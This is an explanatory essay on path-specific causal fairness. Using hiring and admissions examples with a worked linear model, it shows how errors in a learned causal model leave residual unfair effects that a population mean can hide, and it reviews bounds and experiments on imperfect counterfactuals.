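# How errors in a learned causal model affect path-specific fairness

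## What path-specific fairness asks of a causal model

Path-specific fairness is a standard for decisions about people, such as whom to hire, admit or lend money to. It requires that a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, have no influence on the decision along causal paths that people have judged illegitimate. The attribute may still influence the decision along other paths. The idea belongs to causal fairness, a line of machine learning research that took shape around 2017. Its researchers define discrimination by what causes a decision, whereas older definitions compare rates of acceptance or error between groups.

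The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, report that 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women were admitted, out of 4,526 applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates, so gender influenced admission through department choice. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, argue that whether this influence is unfair depends on whose responsibility is in question. The college might be blameless while society is at fault, if discouragement had kept women out of certain departments. But if the college lowered admission rates in the departments women prefer, the same path would be unfair on the college's part. Whether a path is unfair is therefore an ethical judgement, which the data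 may not settle. US law makes a similar distinction. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that harms one group more than another can still be lawful if the business needs it, as Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis*.

Once people have labelled each causal path as fair or unfair, separating the influence along each path requires a causal model. Several methods learn this model from data and use it to correct a person's features before making a decision. If the learned model is wrong, the correction may leave some of the unfair influence in the features or overcorrect for it.

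### A hiring decision as a graph

*Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of hiring for a physically demanding job. Each applicant has a gender A (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), qualifications Q, a number of children D and physical strength M. The employer's decision Y is 1 if the applicant is hired. A causal graph, a diagram of arrows without cycles, shows which variables directly affect which. In this example, A and Q each have arrows to D, M and Y, and D and M have arrows to Y.

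That gives gender three routes to the decision. A → Y is plain discrimination. A → D → Y is also unfair, since an employer should not reject women because they might have children. A → M → Y is fair because the job needs strength, even though this requirement will favor men on average. D and M are called mediators because gender affects them and they affect the decision.

An employer could remove both unfair routes by ignoring A and D, but Chikahara and colleagues object that this may waste information. Suppose gender barely affects how many children an applicant has, but that number depends heavily on something unrecorded that matters for the job (their example is communication skills). Dropping D would then make predictions much less accurate while barely improving fairness. The more ambitious plan is to keep D and remove only the part of it that comes from gender.

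For that one needs structural equations. A structural equation is a function that gives a variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything unobserved that affects the variable. Chikahara and colleagues give these as an illustration:

D = A + U_D × Q

M = 3A + 0.5Q + U_M

The noise terms U_D and U_M differ from person to person. The equation for M is an additive noise model because it adds the noise to a function of M's direct causes. The equation for D is not, because its noise multiplies Q. The equation for the decision is known, since it is the decision rule itself, which the employer wrote or trained and can inspect. The account of how gender affects the features has to come from data or expertise.

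### One applicant, two worlds

Suppose a man has qualifications of 4, three children and a strength of 7, and we want to know what his features would have been if gender had acted on him as it acts on a woman. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) set out the standard three-step procedure for working this out, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

1. Infer the noise from what is known about the person (abduction). His three children give 3 = 1 + U_D × 4, so U_D is 0.5. His strength gives 7 = 3 + 2 + U_M, so U_M is 2.
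2. Change the sensitive attribute (action). For path-specific fairness, this means setting A to 0 along the unfair paths only.
3. Recompute whatever lies downstream, with the same noise (prediction). His number of children becomes 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.

The counterfactual must keep his noise term of 0.5. A woman with the same features as him, qualifications of 4 and three children, has a noise term of 0.75, so she is not his counterfactual counterpart, who has two children. Kusner and colleagues discuss this distinction in their supplement because a predictor can be counterfactually fair and still seem to depend on the sensitive attribute when one compares people with the same features.

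The unfair effect is Y₁ − Y₀, the change in one person's decision when the sensitive attribute A switches from 0 to 1 along the unfair paths only. Y₀ is the decision with A = 0 on every path, and Y₁ is the decision with A = 1 on the unfair paths and A = 0 elsewhere. In this example, the employer adds up 5A + Q + D + M (the weights are arbitrary) and hires anyone who reaches 15. This man's strength is 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 in both decisions, because the path through strength is fair and so keeps A = 0. His total for Y₀ is 0 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, so he is rejected. His total for Y₁ is 5 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 16, so he is hired, and his unfair effect is 1 − 0 = 1.

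Using women as the baseline is a convention. Chikahara and colleagues mention in a footnote that one may equally use men. The man's strength then stays at 7, and his totals are 19 as he is and 13 with gender switched on the unfair paths. At a hiring bar of 15, his gender decides the outcome under either baseline. At a bar of 18, it decides the outcome only when men are the baseline, because 10 and 16 both fall short while 13 and 19 lie on either side of the bar. So even with a perfect causal model, whether a given man counts as unfairly treated can depend on the choice of baseline, which has nothing to do with data.

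Nobody has a perfect model. Records show how many children this man has, but not how many he would have had as a woman. Without the equations, step 1 is impossible, and the unfair effect for him may not be recoverable from any amount of data. Researchers can instead hope to control some summary of unfair effects.

### Three requirements, and who can slip through

The weakest requirement in use is a mean unfair effect of zero over the whole population:

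E[Y₁ − Y₀] = 0

Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser constrain this quantity in their 2018 method, fair inference on outcomes (FIO). One can estimate it under fairly mild assumptions because it depends only on the overall hiring rate in each of the two hypothetical worlds.

A stricter requirement is that the conditional mean unfair effect, the average over people who share the same observed features x, be zero for every x:

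E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x] = 0 for every x

Chikahara and colleagues call this individual-level fairness and take the definition from *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Chiappa and Gillam target it with their method, path-specific counterfactual fairness (PSCF). PSCF uses learned structural equations to correct the features on unfair paths, then bases decisions on the corrected values.

Strictest of all is a probability of individual unfairness (PIU) of zero. PIU, which Chikahara and colleagues introduced, is the share of people whose unfair effect is not zero:

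P(Y₁ ≠ Y₀) = 0

If PIU is zero, the conditional means are zero, and if the conditional means are zero, the overall mean is zero. Neither implication holds in reverse, as an example with four women and three hiring rules can show. Two of the women share one set of features, and the other two share another. Each woman has also drawn a lottery number, which is not a recorded feature.

- Rule 1: at Q = 4, hire men and reject women; at Q = 2, hire women and reject men.
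- Rule 2: hire women with even lottery numbers and men with odd ones.
- Rule 3: hire on qualifications and strength alone.

| Applicant | Features | Lottery number | Unfair effect, rule 1 | Unfair effect, rule 2 | Unfair effect, rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | Q = 4, D = 2, M = 4 | even | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Woman 2 | Q = 4, D = 2, M = 4 | odd | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Woman 3 | Q = 2, D = 1, M = 5 | even | −1 | −1 | 0 |
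| Woman 4 | Q = 2, D = 1, M = 5 | odd | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Mean unfair effect | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional means | | | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| PIU | | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 1 discriminates crudely in two directions, and the mean unfair effect does not reflect this at all. Kusner and colleagues had warned that a constraint on an average effect can be satisfied even when half the people suffer strong discrimination and the other half benefit from it.

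Under rule 2, every woman has an even chance and would have had the same chance as a man, so all the conditional means are zero. Yet each of the four would have got the opposite decision. "Individual-level fairness" is therefore somewhat too strong a name, since it still averages over people with identical features. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about medical treatments in *Path-specific harm decomposition*: an average effect within a subgroup still compares two averages, so it does not show how many members of the subgroup are worse off. Their measure counts only people whom a treatment harms, whereas PIU counts a changed decision in either direction.

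The problem with rule 2 depends on its lottery. If the recorded features alone determine the decision, all women with the same features have the same Y₀, so their unfair effects cannot have opposite signs and can average zero only if each effect is zero. The same then holds for men, provided qualifications and noise have the same distribution among men as among women. Individual-level fairness and a PIU of zero are therefore equivalent when the rule is deterministic and the noise is unrelated to gender. They can differ when the decision involves chance or when the noise is related to the sensitive attribute.

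Kusner and colleagues considered requiring the decision to be the same in both worlds with probability one, which is similar to requiring zero PIU. They preferred to require only that the decision have the same probabilities in both worlds. They found it unclear whether independent randomness in a decision is unfair to anyone. Their doubt seems right for a fresh coin toss, but it is harder to accept for rule 2, where the number is already drawn and gender decides whether it wins.

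### Counterfactual fairness counts every path

Path-specific fairness grew out of an earlier and simpler standard. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for a person with any features x and attribute a, the chance of each decision is the same as it would have been had the attribute taken another value a′:

P(Y with A = a | X = x, A = a) = P(Y with A = a′ | X = x, A = a)

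The switch from a to a′ runs along every causal path. In the hiring example, an employer who selects for strength would fail, because the man would have been weaker as a woman. In the Berkeley example, department choice would count against the university. Chiappa and Gillam proposed the path-specific version for such cases, and Kusner and colleagues sketched another in their supplement. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts complete invariance with a standard that lets institutions decide which paths are admissible.

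Counterfactual fairness is not quite stricter than path-specific fairness, because influences along different paths can cancel. An example from Yan and colleagues applies here, with gender in place of the treatment and a hiring decision in place of the outcome. The example has one mediator, and only the direct path is unfair.

| Half of the population | A = 0 on both paths | A = 1 on the direct path only | A = 1 on both paths |
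|---|---|---|---|
| First half | hired | rejected | hired |
| Second half | rejected | hired | rejected |

The rule is counterfactually fair for everyone because switching gender along all paths at once changes no one's decision. Switching it along only the direct path changes everyone's decision, so PIU is 1, but the mean unfair effect is again zero.

Wu and colleagues put most of these standards into one scheme by specifying which paths count and which of a person's features to hold fixed before averaging. Counting all paths and holding all features fixed gives counterfactual fairness, while counting only some paths and holding no features fixed gives the mean unfair effect. PIU does not fit the scheme because it is not a difference between averages.

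Both standards depend on the causal model in the same way, as an example from Kusner and colleagues shows. An insurer sets prices from the colour of a car, X. Aggressive drivers, who have more accidents, prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, A, who drive no more aggressively than others. Then X = αA + βU and Y = γU, where U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate. Pricing on colour alone overcharges that race. Pricing by a linear regression on both colour and race gives exactly γU, because the coefficient on race cancels the part of X that comes from race, so the insurer has to use race to remove its effect from the price. But the cancellation is exact only if the equation for X is right. If race affected colour preference more strongly in cities than in rural areas, subtracting the same amount for every member of that race would leave some of the effect of race in the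 price.

### How a learned model can differ from the true one

A mismatch is any difference between the learned causal model and the true one. Chiappa and Gillam wrote that, with their own correction, "fairness is most likely not achieved" under a mismatch, and they added a remedy. Chikahara and colleagues, describing the later published version of the method, say it can achieve individual-level fairness when the mismatch is slight. The effect on fairness depends a good deal on the kind of mismatch.

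The learned function may have the wrong shape. Suppose that being a man adds one child at Q = 2 and two children at Q = 4, with equal numbers of applicants at each level, but the learned equation allows only a constant gap. The best constant is 1.5. Correcting the men's number of children then subtracts 0.5 too much for the less qualified and 0.5 too little for the better qualified, although these errors average to zero. The error ends up in the inferred noise, which now depends on gender even though the true noise does not. Chiappa and Gillam describe this case.

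A learned model can also be wrong about how the noise enters an equation. Suppose the true equation is D = (1 + A) × U, with U averaging 1, so that women have one child on average and men two. An additive noise model, D = 1 + A + noise, reproduces both averages. For a man with four children, the true noise is 2 and his female counterpart has two children, but the additive model subtracts one and gives her three. For a man with two children, both models give one. The additive model's error grows with a person's distance from the average for their gender. Non-additive noise does not always cause such errors. In the hiring equation D = A + U_D × Q, the noise scales the effect of qualifications, but the effect of gender is exactly one child for everybody, so subtracting one is correct.

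A hidden common cause is an unobserved variable that affects two or more variables in the graph. Suppose that having children also affects strength (an arrow from D to M) and that the route from gender through children to strength is unfair too. Suppose also that chronic illness, which the employer does not record, lowers both the number of children and strength. A regression of strength on children will mix the effects of children and illness, and the correction to strength will be wrong by the same proportion as the coefficient. More data of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but will not remove the bias.

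Finally, the graph may be wrong. If the modeller leaves out the arrow from D to M, strength gets no correction, however well the remaining equations fit. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, calls detailed knowledge of the graph a demanding assumption in practice, and algorithms that infer graphs from data do not reliably provide that knowledge. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares several of these algorithms on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records. PC finds multiple directed paths from sex to salary, while FCI leaves most of the same relationships unresolved.

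Researchers tend to study these errors one at a time. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, 2026) treats the graph as uncertain and assumes no hidden variables. It contrasts this approach with earlier work that took the graph as given and varied the strength of a hidden common cause.

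## A linear model with one missing term

Of these errors, a learned function of the wrong shape is the easiest to trace to a decision. Chiappa and Gillam introduce PSCF with a linear model, then suppose that the true equation for one mediator contains a term the model lacks. They do not calculate how much unfairness this causes. For a simple choice of the missing term, the calculation is short and shows that the unfairness left in a person's score is proportional to the term. This unfairness averages to zero over the population, so checking only the mean unfair effect would miss it.

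### The model and its correction

The model has a sensitive attribute A (0 or 1), a feature C that A does not affect, two mediators M and L, and an outcome Y to predict. Apart from constants, which play no part in what follows, the equations are:

M = m_A·A + m_C·C + U_M

L = l_A·A + l_C·C + l_M·M + U_L

Y = y_A·A + y_C·C + y_M·M + y_L·L + U_Y

In each coefficient, the lowercase letter shows the affected variable and the subscript shows the cause, so l_M is the effect of M on L. The noise terms are independent of each other and have mean zero. Chiappa and Gillam use nearly the same graph for the Adult census data, with sex as A, age and nationality as C, marital status as M, education as L and income as Y.

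The direct path A → Y is unfair, and so is every path that starts with A → M, including A → M → L → Y. The path A → L → Y is fair. In a linear model the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients, and the effects of different paths add up. Switching A from 0 to 1 along the unfair paths therefore changes Y by

y_A + m_A × (y_M + y_L × l_M) = y_A + m_A × s

where s stands for the whole effect of M on Y, both direct and through L.

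PSCF takes A = 0 as the baseline and corrects the features of people with A = 1. It first infers their noise terms from the learned equations. It then recomputes M with A set to 0, which gives M − m_A. Next, it recomputes L from the corrected M, which gives L − l_M·m_A. It leaves A at 1 in the equation for L because the path A → L → Y is fair. Finally, it predicts Y from the corrected values, leaving out the term y_A·A.

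Let m_A = 1, l_M = 0.5, y_A = 0.5, y_M = 1 and y_L = 2. Then s = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the unfair effect is 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. For a person with A = 1, M = 4 and L = 5, the corrected values are M = 3 and L = 4.5. The correction lowers the prediction by 1 through M, 1 through L and 0.5 through the direct path, for a total of 2.5, which equals the unfair effect.

The correction depends on m_A and l_M, the two coefficients on the unfair route through the mediators. PSCF uses the same equation to infer U_L and to rebuild L, so any errors in l_A and l_C cancel, and neither coefficient appears in the correction.

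FIO, which constrains the mean unfair effect, predicts from A and C alone, replacing M and L with their averages for people with the same A and C. Chiappa and Gillam compare FIO with PSCF when both have otherwise correct coefficients. PSCF's prediction is then the ordinary prediction for the individual minus the unfair effect, and FIO's is the average prediction for people with the same A and C minus the same amount. PSCF should be more accurate because it keeps individual variation in marital status and education. It does this by carrying the inferred noise into the corrected features, which also lets errors in the equations affect the decision. FIO never uses the individual's M in this model, so a term missing from the equation for M cannot affect its prediction through the inferred noise.

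### The missing term

Suppose now that the true equation for M has an extra term f(A, C):

M = m_A·A + m_C·C + f(A, C) + U_M

If f is non-linear, part of it ends up in the inferred noise, as with the constant gap in the number of children. Chiappa and Gillam plot an example in which the inferred noise has visibly different distributions in the two groups.

The simplest case is f = g·A·C, where C has a standard normal distribution and is independent of A. The effect of A on M is then m_A + g·C, so it varies from person to person. Let p be the share of people with A = 1. Because C averages zero in both groups, the product A·C is uncorrelated with A, and least squares recovers m_A. But the product is correlated with C, so the fitted coefficient of C becomes m_C + p·g. The rest of the missing term, g·C·(A − p), goes into the inferred noise.

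For a person with A = 1 and C = c, PSCF should subtract m_A + g·c from M, but it subtracts only m_A. The corrected M is too high by g·c, the corrected L is too high by l_M·g·c, and the score is too high by s·g·c. With s = 2, g = 0.1 and m_A = 1, the unfair effect on the score through M works out as follows:

| C | True effect of A on M | Effect on the score through M | Amount PSCF removes | Left over |
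|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 |

The last column has a population mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If C were age, PSCF would leave some unfair influence in the scores of older people and overcorrect for younger ones. Everyone with the same C has the same amount left over, so the conditional mean unfair effect on the score is non-zero unless C is exactly 0.

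This error is hard to notice in the fit. If U_M has a variance of 1 and the groups are of equal size, leaving out the term raises the mean squared error of the equation for M from 1 to 1.0025. A moderately large dataset can reveal the error, but only if the analyst looks for the missing term. With A·C added to the regression, the estimate of g typically reaches two standard errors at about 1,600 people. Refitting the same linear equation to more data does not help, because the fit converges to the wrong function.

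Suppose instead that the linear equation is correct, but the sample is small and the estimate of m_A is 0.9 when the true value is 1. PSCF then leaves 0.2 in every person's score, so the mean unfair effect is also 0.2. This sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

The missing term leaves the mean unfair effect at zero only because C is independent of A. Suppose that 80% of people have A = 1, and that C averages 1 among them and 0 among the others, with the same spread in both groups. The true average effect of A on M is then m_A + 0.08, but least squares gives m_A + 0.02 because it weights the two groups differently from a plain average over people. This estimate is 0.06 too low, so the mean unfair effect left in the score is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12.

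### A bound for additive noise

The same reasoning gives a bound for functions of any shape, as long as the noise is additive. Let M = f(A, C) + U_M, and suppose that the learned function f̂ is never wrong by more than e. For a person with A = 1, PSCF computes the corrected M as M − f̂(1, C) + f̂(0, C), and the true counterfactual value is M − f(1, C) + f(0, C). The corrected value is therefore wrong by

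[f̂(0, C) − f(0, C)] − [f̂(1, C) − f(1, C)]

Each bracket is at most e in size, so the corrected feature is wrong by at most 2e. An error that is the same for both values of A cancels. The worst case occurs when the two errors are in opposite directions, as they are with the missing term when the groups are of equal size. At C = 2 the fitted equation is 0.1 too high for A = 0 and 0.1 too low for A = 1, so the corrected M is off by 0.2. Multiplying by s = 2 gives the 0.4 in the table.

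Errors can grow along a chain of mediators. The corrected L has an error of its own, up to twice the error in its equation, and it also inherits the error in M. If L changes by at most K for each unit of M, the inherited part is at most K times the error in M. For a chain in which each mediator depends on the one before, with the same e and K throughout, the last mediator is wrong by at most

2e × (1 + K + K² + …)

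with one term in the sum for each mediator. If K is 0.5, this stays below 4e however long the chain is. If K is 2, it is 14e after three mediators and 62e after five. The score then multiplies these errors again by its own steepness in each feature.

The factor of 2 no longer holds when the noise isn't additive. Suppose M = f(A, C, U), where M always increases with the noise U, and f̂ is within e of f at every value of A, C and U. Inferring U requires inverting f̂, so where M barely changes with U, a small error in f̂ becomes a large error in the inferred U. The bound becomes e × (1 + K₀/k₁), where K₀ is the largest slope of M with respect to U when A = 0, and k₁ is the smallest when A = 1. For additive noise both slopes are 1, so the bound is 2e.

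All of this assumes that e bounds the error everywhere, but an analyst can usually report only an average error. That average can be far smaller than the error in regions where few people have one of the values of A. Take 1,000 people, of whom 100 have C near 2, and suppose 98 of those 100 have A = 1 and two have A = 0. If the learned equation is wrong by 1 for the two, this adds only 0.002 to the mean squared error over the whole sample. But PSCF uses f̂(0, 2) to correct the other 98, so every correction is wrong by 1, and every score by 2. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) makes the usual assumption of overlap, which requires the chance of each value of A to be above zero at every combination of the features that A does not affect. A chance of 2% meets this requirement, but the estimate in such a region rests on very few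 people.

### Small errors and yes/no decisions

So far the unfair effect has been a change in a score, but most of the decisions at issue are yes or no. A small change in the score reverses the decision if it moves the score across the threshold, and otherwise leaves the decision unchanged.

In the example, people with C = 2 have scores that are 0.4 too high when A = 1. A person's baseline score is their score with A = 0 along the unfair paths. Anyone whose baseline score is below the bar by less than 0.4 gets a yes with A = 1 along those paths and a no with A = 0. If this group's baseline scores are normally distributed around the bar with a standard deviation of 1, that is about 16% of the group. For each of them, the unfair effect is 1, as large as under a rule that discriminates openly.

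If the baseline scores have this distribution at every value of C, the probability of individual unfairness over the whole population is about 6.3%. Half of the people affected have C above 0 and an unfair effect of +1, and the other half have C below 0 and an unfair effect of −1, so the mean unfair effect is again zero.

Making g smaller reduces the number of people affected but doesn't help those who remain affected. Halving g roughly halves the 6.3%, but only if scores are spread out near the bar. If a scoring rule gives whole points and a hundred applicants have exactly the 15 points needed, a correction that subtracts 0.01 too much will reject them all. In general, an error of at most r in the score can reverse decisions only for people whose baseline score is within r of the bar. The number of such people depends on the scores and the bar, and can't be determined from how well the causal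 model fits.

### When only the direct path is unfair

The problem disappears if A → Y is the only unfair path. M and L then carry only influence that people have judged fair, so they keep their observed values and PSCF doesn't need to infer any noise. It only fixes A at 0 in the decision rule for everyone. Chikahara and colleagues note that leaving A out of the prediction removes the direct effect completely. Even if the equation for M were badly wrong, the unfair effect would still be exactly zero for each person.

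The first experiment in the 2018 version of the PSCF paper is of this kind. Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley admissions data to favour men, which added a direct path from gender to admission, and they treated the path through department choice as fair. On the altered data, predicting admission from department and gender was 71.6% accurate, predicting it from department alone, without the direct path, was 67.9% accurate, and PSCF was 67.1% accurate. The added bias helped men and hurt women, so neither gender was a suitable baseline, and the method averaged its predictions over both values of A. Department choice needed no correction, but they still passed it through their model's latent variables to see how much information would be lost. The experiment shows that PSCF can remove a direct effect with little loss of accuracy, but it does not test how the method performs when the equation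 for a mediator is wrong.

### "Strong" and "slight" mismatch

The published accounts disagree about how much a mismatch matters. Chiappa and Gillam's 2018 warning covers any mismatch. In the 2019 version, Chiappa, the only named author, limits the warning to a "strong mismatch", in which case their method, PSCF, "would most likely not remove unfairness completely". Chikahara and colleagues cite this version for their claim that PSCF can "eliminate" the conditional mean unfair effect when the mismatch is slight, but the warning about strong mismatch doesn't establish that.

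The missing-term example supports the 2018 wording if fairness means an unfair effect of exactly zero, because any nonzero g leaves some unfair effect in nearly everyone's score. It also supports the 2019 wording, because the remaining effect is proportional to g, so only a large g leaves a large effect. It does not support the word "eliminate", because a slight mismatch only makes the conditional mean unfair effects on the score small. For yes/no decisions, a slight mismatch makes reversals rare if few people are near the bar.

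Chikahara and colleagues explain the claim by pointing out that PSCF fixes the value of A in the learned equations along the unfair paths. That would be enough if nothing else in those equations depended on A, but under a mismatch the inferred noise does. The difference may come from their description of the procedure, in which PSCF draws the noise from its overall distribution without using the value implied by the person's own record. A feature rebuilt this way would contain no information about the person's gender, even under a severe mismatch, but it would also lose the individual information that PSCF is supposed to keep. In Chiappa and Gillam's definition, the noise is inferred from the person's own features, so it includes the missing term.

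The example covers only a missing term in an equation with additive noise. In Chikahara and colleagues' simulation, the noise is multiplicative and PSCF's unfair effects are large. To correct for the missing term, Chiappa and Gillam add a latent variable and train it to be nearly independent of A.

### Tests with imperfect counterfactuals

Several researchers have studied how somewhat inaccurate counterfactual features affect counterfactual fairness. Because that criterion counts all paths together, their work applies only indirectly to path-specific fairness. In the linear model, for example, an error in l_A cancels out of PSCF's correction but would matter if A → L → Y also counted as unfair, while an error in m_A matters in both cases.

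*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that works with any trained predictor. It takes a weighted average of two predictions, one from a person's actual features and one from their estimated counterfactual features. Each prediction's weight is the share of people with the corresponding value of A. If the counterfactuals are right, the method averages the same two predictions for a person and their counterfactual counterpart, so both get the same result whatever the predictor. Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the original predictor is optimal, no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate than this average. They assume that A is independent of the noise and that the noise can be recovered exactly from a person's features and A.

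They then bound the unfairness that can result when the estimated counterfactuals are wrong by up to ε. They measure unfairness by the total effect, the average absolute difference between a person's prediction and their counterpart's, so gains for some people cannot cancel losses for others. If the predictor changes by at most K per unit change in the features, the total effect is at most K × ε. This is because the person's average and the counterpart's average differ only where one uses estimated features and the other uses the true ones. Each such difference is at most K × ε, and the weights add up to 1.

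For additive noise and a single mediator, ε is at most 2e, so this result agrees with the bound above. The averaging does not reduce the error from the missing term either. In the linear example, with every path counted as unfair, the method still gives a person with C = c and their counterpart scores that differ by s·g·c. The result also covers only predictors of limited steepness, such as a smooth function that outputs a probability. A yes/no rule jumps at its threshold, so it has no finite K and the bound does not apply.

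Wrong counterfactuals can also harm accuracy. The estimated features may describe people unlike any in the training data, and the predictor is unreliable for such people. Zhou and colleagues suggest also training the predictor on the estimated counterfactuals, giving each one the real person's outcome. This addresses accuracy, but the bound on the total effect still has the form K × ε.

Ma and colleagues give a guarantee with a similar condition. They train one neural network to generate counterfactual mediators and another to tell these from the real ones, then penalise a predictor for treating the real and generated mediators differently. They prove that this achieves counterfactual fairness if the networks learn the counterfactual distribution well enough. The accuracy needed again depends on steepness, because even when the penalty is zero, the predictions for a person and their true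 counterpart can differ by up to K times the error in the generated mediator. Data also cannot fully determine the true counterfactual, so Ma and colleagues train several generators and penalise the predictor according to the one that makes it look most unfair.

These bounds describe the worst case. In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when noise is deliberately added to counterfactuals. Conformal prediction turns a predictor into one that gives a set of possible answers, such as a range of grades, built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. Guldogan and colleagues want a person and their counterfactual counterpart to get the same set. Their method scores how badly each possible answer fits the person's actual features and their counterfactual features, combines the scores (by averaging them, for example),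 and keeps the answers that fit well enough.

They measured unfairness by how little the two sets overlap, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. There were two synthetic datasets and two real ones. In one real dataset the task was to predict law students' first-year grades, with race as the sensitive attribute, and in the other it was to predict people's professions from their biographies, with gender as the sensitive attribute. For the synthetic and law school data, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the noise terms before computing the counterfactuals. In the synthetic data, this is two-fifths of the noise terms' natural spread. For the biographies, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the numerical representation of the counterfactual text. They also tested the averaging method of Zhou and colleagues. With exact counterfactuals,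 both methods bring the disparity to 0. With noisy ones, the results were:

| Dataset | No correction | Combining scores by averaging | Averaging predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, numerical outcome | 0.713 | 0.118 | 0.115 |
| Synthetic, ten classes | 0.642 | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Law school grades | 0.405 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Professions from biographies | 0.199 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

Guldogan and colleagues call the increase in disparity from noisy counterfactuals slight. That is fair for the law school data, where about 7% of the original disparity remains after their correction, but less so for the biographies, where 55% remains. Disparity rose with the amount of noise for every method they tried, but all the corrected methods still did better than no correction. The total effect of Zhou and colleagues' averaged predictions was also lower than that of the uncorrected predictor, at 0.189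 compared with 1.219 in the synthetic data with a numerical outcome, and 0.049 compared with 0.094 for the biographies.

The experiments support the view that moderately wrong counterfactuals leave a moderate amount of unfairness. But they are a mild test because the added noise is random and unrelated to anyone's features, whereas a missing term pushes the scores of everyone with the same C in the same direction. The true counterfactuals are also known only for the synthetic data. For the law school data, Guldogan and colleagues fitted a linear causal model and treated its counterfactuals as exact before adding noise, so the 7% does not include any error in the fitted model. They leave the path-specific version of their method to future work.

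A guarantee for a causal model estimated from a finite sample would be more useful than a bound that takes the error as given. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) proves one, but for a predictor's loss rather than for the unfair effect. The predictor is trained to have a low loss even on the worst dataset within a certain distance of the real data, where the distance between a person and their counterfactual counterpart counts as zero. This discourages unfairness, because a predictor that treats the two very differently tends to do badly on one of them. With an estimated causal model and data on N people, the worst-case loss is close to the best achievable, and the gap shrinks as N grows. But a low worst-case loss does not imply that a person and their counterpart get the same decision.

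For their theorem, Ehyaei and colleagues also assume that the noise is additive and that the error in the estimated distance shrinks in proportion to N^(−η) for some positive η. If η is less than a half, this error shrinks more slowly than the ordinary sampling error and dominates the gap in large samples. The second assumption fails when a linear model lacks the term g·A·C, because the model's estimate of how A affects M stays wrong by g·C however large the sample is.

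## Making the inferred noise independent of the sensitive attribute

When the equation for a mediator lacks a term, part of that term ends up in the noise PSCF infers for each person, and the noise then carries information about A into the corrected features. Chiappa and Gillam propose keeping only a part of the noise whose distribution is nearly the same for both values of A, and rebuilding the features from that part. This can work when the missing term gives the two groups visibly different noise. But some missing terms leave the two distributions identical, and in some datasets the true noise differs between the groups.

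### Splitting the noise

In the linear model, the equation for M becomes

M = m_A·A + m_C·C + H + η

where H is a latent (unobserved) variable and η is whatever noise remains. The model gives a probability distribution of H for each person, based on their features. Averaging these distributions over everyone with A = 1, and separately over everyone with A = 0, gives one distribution for each group. Training penalises the difference between the two. The correction then uses the person's average H in place of the full inferred noise.

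Adding H without the penalty does not help. When Chiappa and Gillam tried this, H absorbed the missing term, just as the noise had. Although the model gave H the same distribution in both groups, the values inferred from real people still differed between them. Kusner and colleagues also use latent variables but, as Chiappa and Gillam point out, don't enforce their independence from A.

If H and η are both normally distributed, the data cannot determine how much of the noise belongs to H, because M depends only on their sum. A person's average H is then a fixed fraction of their inferred noise, and training can lower the penalty just by shrinking that fraction. If the fraction reaches zero, the groups match perfectly, but H carries no information about anyone.

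### The autoencoder

For non-linear relationships, Chiappa and Gillam use a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that infers latent variables from data and a decoder that rebuilds the data from them. With the mediators M and L, it works as follows:

1. The encoder takes a person's A, C, M and L, and outputs a mean and a variance for each of two latent variables, H_M and H_L. It does not use the outcome Y, which is unknown for a new applicant.
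2. The decoder predicts M from A, C and H_M, then L from A, C, M and H_L, and finally Y from A, C, M and L.
3. Training adjusts both networks to fit the data well while keeping the penalty low. A weight β sets how much the penalty counts.
4. To correct a new person's features, the method draws H_M and H_L from the encoder's distributions. It samples a corrected M with A at the baseline, then a corrected L from that M with A at its actual value, because A → L is fair. It predicts Y with A at the baseline, repeats the whole step several hundred times and averages the predictions.

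The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two samples are. It relies on a similarity score that is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the values move apart. In the 2019 version of the paper, Chiappa writes it out for each latent variable:

penalty = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 0 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

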